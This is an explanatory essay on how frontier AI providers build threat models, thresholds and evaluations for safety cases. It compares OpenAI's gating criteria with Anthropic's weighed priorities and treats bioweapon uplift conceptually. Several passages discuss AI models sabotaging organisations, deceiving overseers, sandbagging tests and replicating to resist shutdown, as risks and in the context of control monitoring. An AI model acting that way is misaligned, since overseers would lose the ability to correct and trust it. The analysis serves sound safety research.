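# Threat modelling in frontier AI safety cases: how providers define the risks a model is tested against

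## What a threat model is and what it does in a safety case

The companies that develop and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are called providers. They usually test a model before release for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. No test measures danger in general, so the provider first has to decide which harm it is concerned about, who or what would cause that harm and by which steps, how much the AI would help, and how bad the result would be. A threat model is a stated account of all this. The provider builds tests to fit the threat model and uses the results to argue that release is safe enough. Even a sound test can still give a reassuring result if it was built for the wrong threat.

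Published threat models for frontier AI are only a few years old. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of a safety framework, a policy in which a provider states which severe risks it assesses and what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grading such policies from A to F. That same May, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published by December 2025. From 2025 on, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 made part of this voluntary practice a legal requirement. Both laws build partly on the companies' own frameworks, according to *Anthropic's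 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### Five terms and one example

A threat model might describe a person who has studied some biology at university, wants to turn a known pathogen into a weapon, and asks an AI model for help.

The risk domain here is biological weapons. A domain is a broad area of danger, and this one also includes very different cases, such as a well-funded team designing a new pathogen. The threat model is narrower and covers only a novice who makes and releases a known agent with an AI model's help, killing many people. It can include several threat scenarios, also called pathways, each a specific chain of steps to the harm. In one scenario from Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently.

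A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the provider considers the threat serious enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The model's uplift is the difference between what a novice can do with the model and what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, though its wording covers deploying a weapon as well as making one.

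An evaluation is a test that helps the provider judge whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Neither result is the threshold itself, so someone still has to decide what a benchmark score implies about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

Providers and their observers use the term "threat model" loosely. Many entries in METR's table of "covered threat models" are whole domains, such as "Cybersecurity". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report treats all risks from automated AI research as one threat model, and elsewhere lists at least eight numbered pathways, one of which is the sabotage of decisions inside major governments. So the number of threat models a provider has means little unless the reader knows what the provider counts as one.

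### Where the term comes from

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines it as a description of the capabilities that a designer assumes an attacker has, including what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how much of the system they control. A threat model identifies the threats that concern the designer and rules others out of scope. Some threats have to be ruled out because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. The guide's model of the internet assumes that the attacker can read, delete or forge almost any message travelling between two computers, but has not broken into either computer. Under these assumptions, a designer can show that a message stays secret in transit, but the guarantee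 does not apply if someone has taken over one of the computers.

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems adopted the idea. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, breaks a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues for specifying one because, without it, a security claim is often either unfalsifiable, since the designer can dismiss every successful attack as one the defence was never meant to stop, or trivially falsifiable, since the claim covers all attackers and a very strong one can refute it.

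Security engineers also tie threat modelling to a particular system. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has its working groups draw a diagram of the system and look for threats to each component. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) contrasts this with risk modelling, which needs no diagram. For example, one can list what might go wrong at a wedding without diagramming the vendors and the venue.

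The novice with the pathogen does not fit this picture well, because the AI is the tool and the people who get hurt are elsewhere. A diagram of the threat would have to include suppliers, laboratories and hospitals. By W3C's distinction, much of what AI providers call threat modelling is closer to risk modelling. A network engineer assumes what the attacker can do and checks whether the defence holds, whereas an AI provider assumes what the novice can do alone and then has to measure what the novice can do with the model, which may change with every release.

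The threat model changes again when the AI is the actor. OpenAI's thresholds cover both what a system might help someone do and what it "might be able to do on its own". A security engineer can assume that the burglar wants the jewels, but a provider has to find out whether its model is misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. The provider therefore needs evidence of how the model tends to behave, as well as tests of what it can do. The older kind of threat model still applies, because people also try to steal models and trick them past their safeguards, and in those cases the AI is the thing under attack.

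### The safety case, and the chain that leads to it

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies this definition from safety engineering to frontier AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

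- the scope, meaning the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds;
- the objectives, meaning what would count as safe enough;
- the argument that the system meets those objectives;
- the evidence for the argument.

In their illustration, risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million per year. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Showing that the developer followed good procedure or ran the best available tests is not enough.

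Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when people began to doubt that following design rules made a plant safe. Critics say that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review and that a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

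Their sketch for a current AI model uses an "inability argument" that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it lacks each of the abilities on a list. The argument can be no stronger than this list, which comes from the threat models.

OpenAI has published most of the route from a worry to a published verdict. Part of it is in the *Preparedness Framework*, and part in a second document that OpenAI (2026) released on May 28 to explain how its practices line up with the new laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. For the novice with the pathogen, the route runs like this:

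1. **Choice of risk.** OpenAI decides, by criteria of its own, that biological attack belongs among the severe harms it tracks.
2. **Pathway.** Specialists work out how a novice would get from the intention to the weapon, and where a model would make a difference. The industry body behind the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls domain expertise "paramount" here.
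3. **Threshold.** OpenAI fixes the level of help to novices that would call for more protection.
4. **Test.** Evaluators run tests that stand in for the real ability, with the worrying scores set in advance. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule that out.
5. **Safeguards.** If the model is over the threshold, OpenAI adds measures such as output filters, restricted access and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
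6. **Residual risk.** OpenAI judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If it is too high, the model stays back until further measures bring it down.
7. **Publication.** OpenAI writes down why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and reports tests and safeguards in the document released with the model.

### An error at the start of the chain

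Each step uses the output of the previous one, and no later step checks whether the original choice of pathway was right. Suppose a provider believes that novices are held back by a lack of knowledge, when the real obstacle is their poor laboratory skills. It defines the threshold in terms of knowledge, tests the model with questions, filters the answers to dangerous questions and finds little residual risk. A model that is mediocre at answering questions but very good at explaining why an experiment failed would pass, even though the provider carried out every later step as planned.

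Leaving out a whole domain has a broader effect. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, choosing to handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework then had no persuasion threshold, so a model could become far more persuasive without crossing one. OpenAI may well have been right to do this, and in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. But that document, written with the new laws in mind, again lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, with an approach that OpenAI calls exploratory and no worked-out tiers. A reader who saw only test results from the year in between could not have told whether persuasion was harmless or had just been left out of the framework.

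Errors made later in a safety case are easier to see than a threat missing from the threat model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on an unreleased system, "Model 2", and admitted to less confidence in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, took this as a sign that Anthropic finds its own models hard to understand. The people running the tests could notice this problem themselves. The same risk report disclosed a worse lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Anyone who looked could recognise this as a failure, since Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons already called for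 filters. When a threat model omits a threat, it calls for no safeguards against it, so reviewers have no missing safeguard to notice.

The EU's code of practice has providers repeatedly identify, analyse and mitigate risks until the risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the process ends when all *identified* risks are acceptable, so it also depends on which risks the provider identifies.

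People seem to catch bad threat models by arguing about them. An internal team and METR both reviewed the pilot risk report Anthropic wrote in 2025. Both endorsed its risk estimate but doubted some of its argument and evidence, and Anthropic says drafting the report and having it reviewed led it to "substantially revise" its threat models. In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can join the argument only if they know what the provider left out. Rescorla and Korver's rule about naming what is out of scope helps with that, and OpenAI did at least announce its decision on persuasion.

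### Which document carries which part

Providers spread the chain over several documents. The safety framework sets out the chosen risks, the thresholds and the promised safeguards. It applies to all of a provider's frontier models and contains no evidence that any particular one is safe, so it is not a safety case, but it can provide the structure for one. Buhl and colleagues add the condition that the developer must justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

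Providers publish a system card, which some call a model card, when they release a model. It reports the model's tests and safeguards, which cover the evidence and much of the scope of a safety case. But if the card's reasoning is only that the model did not cross the provider's thresholds, its argument depends on the framework and has the same gaps as the framework's threat models. Without a defence of those thresholds, the card is material for a safety case rather than a safety case itself.

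Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a safety case. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its models together. Each report has to include the threat models and the criteria for choosing them, the evidence on each model, the safeguards, and the risk that remains for each threat. Anthropic wrote the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) about Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for covering other models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. In a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the threat, the model's capabilities and the safeguards, then judges the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

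The weak part is the objective. "Very low but not negligible" is an estimate, and a safety case needs a standard to compare it with. Anthropic's policy contains possible standards, such as a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic recommends these to the whole industry but says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its policy also allows for a report that finds significant risk in absolute terms and defends going ahead because of the benefits, or because competitors pose similar risks anyway. Such a report may be candid and well argued, but it would be a case for accepting a risk rather than a case that the system is safe.

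## How providers decide which risks count

A general-purpose model could contribute to more kinds of harm than any company can study closely. Anthropic researches child safety, political bias, self-harm and the labour market, among other subjects, but leaves these out of its risk reports. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company says it expects to develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin", and hopes that some of those safeguards will carry over to other risks. OpenAI narrows its list in a similar way, and both companies have published the criteria they use.

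### The published criteria

OpenAI's criteria come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on them. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists. OpenAI calls the first list Tracked Categories. It measures these capabilities at every major release and prepares safeguards for the moment a model crosses a threshold. A capability goes on the list if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

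1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm, a term OpenAI defines with numbers.
4. **Net new.** Nobody can yet bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
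5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The list covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model more capable). The other list, Research Categories, covers capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm.

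OpenAI has not replaced these criteria quickly. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* used the framework to rate the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two threshold levels. By then OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

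Anthropic's criteria are in an appendix to the February report. When it decides which threat models to prioritise, it considers:

- whether the potential damage is high and the likelihood of that damage is also high;
- whether AI has a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute;
- whether the scenario survives a comparison with history, so that attacks that have been rare or done little damage get lower priority unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern;
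- some additional factors, such as whether work on this threat would help with other priority threats, and how hard it would be to get early warning and respond in time.

This produced four risk categories in February: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models inside the organisations that use them, and automated research and development.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, gives a third list in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It describes four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework: the model adds to the risk beyond what a substitute such as a search engine would; the effects could be severe and large in scale; there is a credible pathway to extreme harm; and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, often without adequate warning. The Forum says frameworks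 are "especially valuable" for such risks, which is looser than requiring a risk to have these features before a framework covers it. The list closely resembles OpenAI's, except that it has no equivalent of "measurable".

### Gates and weights

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of its criteria, so a very high score on one cannot make up for failing another. OpenAI's wording is "if" rather than "only if", which alone would leave it free to track other capabilities. But it defines Research Categories as capabilities that do not meet the criteria, so failing one is enough to keep a capability off the tracked list. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives the same interpretation.

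Anthropic weighs its considerations against each other, and does not publish the weights. Enormous potential damage can make up for a low probability, and a lack of early warning can move a threat up the list. The closest thing to a formula is in a footnote about expected damage, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the possible harms:

expected damage = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

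Here each h is the size of one possible harm and each p is its probability. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates this sum, and at other times reasons informally about which threats would probably have a high sum.

Probability plays little part in OpenAI's list of criteria. "Plausible" requires a pathway to the harm, but that pathway can have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to it. Severity makes no difference above the minimum, so a threat that could kill five thousand people passes just as one that could kill five million does.

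Suppose a provider is choosing among three threats and looks ten years ahead. The threats and all the numbers below are invented.

| Threat | Possible outcomes over ten years | Expected deaths | OpenAI's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known poison gas with a model's help | 1% chance of 100 deaths, plus 0.1% chance of 5,000 deaths | 1 + 5 = 6 | Passes all five |
| Popular AI health advice slowly steers patients away from treatments that work | 20% chance of 50,000 deaths | 10,000 | Fails "instantaneous or irremediable", because doctors could notice and the provider could fix it |
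| Models plant hidden flaws in the software that runs power grids, and nobody has a test for this | 0.01% chance of 50 million deaths | 5,000 | Fails "measurable" |

A provider that uses gates tracks only the poison gas risk. Ranked by expected damage, poison gas comes last, and the power grid risk is more than 800 times worse. Health advice ranks first by expected damage, but it might not under Anthropic's full list, because the provider would see that problem coming and have time to respond. Early warning matters a lot for prevention, so the power grid risk could well rank first even with half as many expected deaths as health advice.

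The example also shows that weighing depends too heavily on uncertain probabilities. If the chance of the power-grid disaster is one in ten million rather than one in ten thousand, the expected deaths fall from 5,000 to 5, which is fewer than for the poison gas. Without a test or a precedent, the provider has almost no basis for choosing between those two probabilities, so anyone who wanted to keep or drop the threat could pick whichever one suited them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that numerical risk estimates for frontier AI, where they exist, often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. Gates are much less exposed to this problem. For example, the poison gas would stay on the list even if its probability were a hundred times lower.

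Anthropic's comparison with history is a partial remedy, since it requires analysts to explain why AI would make a rare kind of attack common. It also favours threats that resemble past ones. OpenAI's "net new" test is easier to pass than its name suggests, because old kinds of attack can qualify. A poison gas attack, for example, is new "by that threat actor" if the attacker could not have managed it before, and new "for that cost" if it is cheaper than before.

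The criteria leave OpenAI plenty of discretion. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models for tracked capabilities, and the framework does not go through all five criteria for each capability. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, for example, although faster AI research kills nobody directly. The worry is that new capabilities and risks would appear faster than OpenAI's oversight could deal with them. OpenAI justified the decision by calling the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and by noting that it has separate tests for it. "Undermining Safeguards", a model's ability and tendency to deceive its overseers or sabotage the measures that constrain it, also does much of its harm by making other risks worse, but OpenAI put it in the Research Categories. This difference is defensible, because a research speed-up is probably easier to measure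 than a tendency to deceive. In that case, though, OpenAI separated the two by how well it can test for them rather than by how dangerous they are.

Anthropic uses expected-damage reasoning to justify treating sabotage as a priority. Its example is sabotage by AI models that makes a global catastrophe 50 per cent more likely. If the chance of catastrophe were 2 per cent, such sabotage would raise it to 3 per cent, adding half as much expected harm as the catastrophe already carried. Anthropic concludes that the potential impact of sabotage is nearly as big as that of the catastrophes themselves. Under this method, a threat can rank near the top even if it causes no deaths directly.

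OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not include them in its four categories. It monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks through separate threat-intelligence work. Anthropic's published criteria would not obviously exclude cyberattacks, and different estimates could put them on the list.

### How bad is bad enough

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other safety work.

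Anthropic sets a higher threshold and does not state it as a number. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its plain meaning and covers statutory definitions, which can set far lower thresholds, in separate documents.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers share no standard threshold for how much harm a risk must involve to count, and suggests severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

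The same event can meet one of these bars and not another. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet the Forum's bar but not OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 4,000 people would meet OpenAI's bar, but it is hard to argue that it would fundamentally destabilise global systems, as Anthropic's definition describes. Anthropic nonetheless has a category for known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups. Either it has much deadlier attacks in mind or it applies its definition with some flexibility. It is more specific about novel weapons, where it refers to potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

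Outsiders can check a decision against a number, at least roughly. OpenAI's number, however, has no time period, so it is unclear whether a thousand deaths a year for five years would count. It is also unclear whether "economic damage" includes lost wages or only destroyed property. Anthropic's wording gives outsiders even less to check, although it also means nobody can rule out a threat on a technicality.

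### Hard cases

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it wrote that its framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they fail. Severity seems the most likely, because OpenAI had just cited its definition of severe harm and because a manipulated election has no obvious death toll. Persuasion might also fail other criteria, since governments and parties ran influence campaigns long before AI, although at greater cost, and opinions tend to shift gradually.

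OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, citing its work on content provenance (recording where an image or text came from) and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California. That may be right, but it concerns who should deal with the problem, which none of the five criteria covers. The Frontier Model Forum makes a more relevant point, that countries broadly agree about the risks in safety frameworks, while culture may affect how people see other AI risks. For example, people disagree about where campaigning ends and manipulation begins, but not about what counts as a bioweapon.

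Anthropic also keeps its work on elections outside its risk reports, so weighing and gates gave the same result in this case, though they could have given different ones. If mass manipulation made a major war slightly more likely, Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage would apply to persuasion too, and the expected damage could be large.

In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the Research Categories. It reasons that basic design information is public, but the expertise to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which makes the threat less plausible. OpenAI adds that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting, so the threat is hard to measure. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do.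 Within the category, it prioritises research on nuclear risks, which it expects to be much more severe than radiological ones.

The reasons for the move apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so require neither fissile material nor a classified bomb design. OpenAI calls the risks "related but distinct" and gives no separate argument for moving them. Its newer legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, lists nuclear and radiological attacks by name, but its descriptions of the two higher capability tiers mention only biological and chemical threats.

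A nuclear weapon would do enormous damage, but physical barriers keep the probability low. Multiplying severity by probability would not settle whether to include nuclear weapons, because the result depends on how low the probability is. Anthropic's four categories leave them out.

**Autonomous replication** is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. It seems to meet the "severe" and "net new" criteria easily, and harm from a model that resists shutdown is almost by definition hard to remedy. OpenAI keeps it in the Research Categories because the threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature", but plans to make it a Tracked Category if the evidence warrants it.

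OpenAI's definition covers only models that do all this without also using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. If a model hacked into other companies' servers to copy itself, the relevant tests would be those for cybersecurity. This exclusion makes the untracked part of the danger smaller, perhaps much smaller, since it is difficult to picture a model surviving for long against determined opponents without any hacking. But it also splits one scenario between two lists, only one of which has thresholds. Anthropic instead treats a model's escape and independent operation as one pathway within sabotage, a threat it has already prioritised.

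Mass unemployment could pass OpenAI's severity criterion through financial losses alone. If five million people each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the loss would be $250 billion a year. The fifth criterion, that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", is harder to meet because jobs disappear over months and years, and governments can respond with benefits, retraining or new taxes. But a slow harm would still pass if nothing feasible could remedy it, so someone who believes that AI will make most human labour permanently worthless could argue that job loss belongs on the list.

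Anthropic tracks AI's effect on work through its Economic Index, outside its risk reports. Its criteria suggest a reason: it puts more emphasis on prevention where early warning is hard to get, and data on jobs provides early warning. But Anthropic weighs its criteria, so a sufficiently alarming estimate of job loss could still put it on the list. OpenAI requires every criterion to be met, so job loss stays off its list, however large, as long as a remedy is feasible. Anthropic already includes one broadly political harm in its category for automated research, which covers the possibility that very fast progress, even under human control, upsets the balance of power within and between countries.

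### Dangers nobody can test for yet

Four of OpenAI's criteria concern the harm itself, while "measurable" concerns which tests exist. A danger that nobody knows how to test for is no smaller, and may be worse, because a provider could release a dangerous model without knowing it. The criterion also creates an awkward incentive, since the provider decides how much to spend on developing new tests, and a danger it neglects can stay off the tracked list as a result. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes Tracked Categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". These are the areas where the work is furthest along, which may or may not be the most dangerous ones.

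The practical case for the criterion is that OpenAI controls tracked risks with thresholds, and a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI would have to either block every release or assume that every model is below the threshold, which would protect nobody. It places the risks it cannot yet measure in its Research Categories. For these it promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes.

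Research Categories do answer this, but they offer weaker protection because they have no capability thresholds of their own and OpenAI lists only "potential" responses. Two of these responses apply only if a model reaches the High or Critical level in at least one Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy (a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction), the response is a report on safeguards against misalignment. For undermining safeguards, OpenAI's argument for its safeguards would have to hold up against any such ability that testers have found. A model below High in every Tracked Category would trigger neither response, however deceptive it was. For sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), OpenAI would find a way around the behaviour or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

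Events in 2026 raised some doubt about this arrangement. In August, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also revised its monitoring and extended it to more of its training and testing. The revised system checks for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things, and uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Much of this work concerns behaviour that the framework had left in the Research Categories. OpenAI had identified the problem more than a year earlier, which could be seen as a success for the categories, but it introduced the stronger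 measures after an incident, and a threshold is supposed to bring them in beforehand. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

Anthropic's method does not require a threat to be measurable to get on the list. The list includes novel chemical and biological weapons, even though Anthropic calls this an "inherently uncertain threat model" and rates it "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The difficulty of measurement returns when Anthropic has to assess a threat. It rated the risk from automated research very low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automates all of it, and that this could contribute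 to the same threat.

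## From a feared misuse to a test: actors, steps, baselines and thresholds

After a provider lists biological weapons or cyberattacks as risks, it has to turn each one into a question it can test. Whether a model "helps terrorists" is too vague, so an evaluator might instead test whether people with a biology degree write better laboratory plans with the model than without it, or whether the model can break into a particular network within two days. Arriving at such a question takes several decisions, and two providers that decide differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

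### Finding the step that stops people

The provider first describes the attacker's knowledge, money, equipment and colleagues. This establishes what the attacker lacks, and so what a model could add. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The stronger of the two attackers in Anthropic's policy is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. A careful explanation of a standard laboratory method might help the novice a great deal without helping the programme at all.

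Next, the provider divides the harm into stages. Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and in 2011 analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin applied the idea to computer intrusions. An attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender can win by blocking any one of them. Evaluators use the same fact to work out where help from an AI would matter. If p₁ is the attacker's chance of getting through the first stage, p₂ the chance of getting through the second after passing the first, and so on, then

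chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model cannot raise any of these chances above 1, so help at a stage with chance p can multiply the attacker's overall chance by at most 1/p. Suppose a novice has an 80 per cent chance of making a workable plan, 50 per cent of getting the materials, 2 per cent of producing the weapon and 25 per cent of releasing it effectively. The overall chance is 0.2 per cent. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 0.25 per cent. A model that raised the chance at the production stage from 2 to 40 per cent would raise it to 4 per cent, twenty times the original figure, so production is the stage to test. Release would then have the lowest chance, and a provider that kept testing only production would be testing the wrong stage in the next model.

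Laboratory production is slow, expensive and dangerous to test directly, so evaluators use substitutes. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Anthropic used for its lower biological threshold in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which lists a score of 48 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent when the test's makers gave them questions in their own specialities. Models passed the experts on this test some time ago, but their scores don't show whether a novice using a model has a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of getting through the production stage. The novice still has to describe the failed experiment accurately and carry out the advice by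 hand.

OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators for biological and chemical threats as a whole. It builds safeguards against both but prioritises the biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore pass.

### Help compared with what

Uplift trials represent the threat more closely than question sets do, because they include a person using the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes a trial on acquiring biological weapons, which the company ran for Claude Opus 4 alongside virology tasks, knowledge questions and expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous help). Participants wrote plans, and graders scored them. The group with ordinary internet access averaged 25 per cent and the group that also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5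 times. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 times (50 divided by 38) to 6.3 times (76 divided by 12), a wide range for a decision about mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with the stronger safeguards.

The ratio also depends on what the control group may use. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose novices complete 10 per cent of a task with the tools of 2021, 20 per cent with the best models of 2023, 50 per cent with a rival's model already on sale, and 55 per cent with the new model. The uplift is 5.5 times against the 2021 baseline, 2.75 times against the 2023 baseline and 1.1 times against the rival's model. A provider with a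 threshold of threefold uplift would judge the new model dangerous against the 2021 baseline but acceptable against the other two.

An old baseline lets providers detect risk that builds up over many releases. If every provider compared its new model with whatever was already available, a long series of small steps could take novices from 10 per cent to 90 without any release crossing a threshold. But a comparison with an old baseline shows little about how much the latest release changes the world, which matters to a provider deciding whether to hold a model back. The baseline also gets harder to reproduce each year, because a control group limited to 2021 technology has to avoid the AI that keeps being added to search engines and office software.

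### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic calls its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. The two thresholds differ in almost every choice described so far.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team with recent PhDs |
| Weapon | Known, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Novel, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
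| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon, and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Baseline | No date given | The best AI models of 2023 |

CB-2 covers the work from designing the agent to spreading it. The specialists Anthropic has in mind number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. An earlier wording referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

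Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and treated it as over CB-1 but not over CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model supports the CB-2 decision mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, a less restricted configuration of the model it had released three weeks before. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the full set of biological tests. It also did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce experts.

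The two verdicts are consistent because the thresholds have different requirements. A model can be over CB-1 if it gives a novice enough help at the stage where novices get stuck, even if it is poor at other things. To be over CB-2, it has to replace the specialist across a whole development project, so one serious weakness can keep it below the threshold however well it does elsewhere. But a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs can check a model's calculations and catch its careless mistakes, so a weakness counts against the model replacing the specialist only if it is in work the team cannot do for itself. Anthropic's argument depends mainly on whether the failings it found are of that kind.

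Judging each model against the last one also makes each verdict depend on the previous one. If Mythos 5.1 was much closer to the threshold than Anthropic thought, a model that differs modestly from it could be over the threshold. Anthropic limits this problem by pointing to specific weaknesses that have persisted, which is better evidence than a similar overall score. Still, the margin seems to have been shrinking. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 as well, but was much less sure than it had been for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers.

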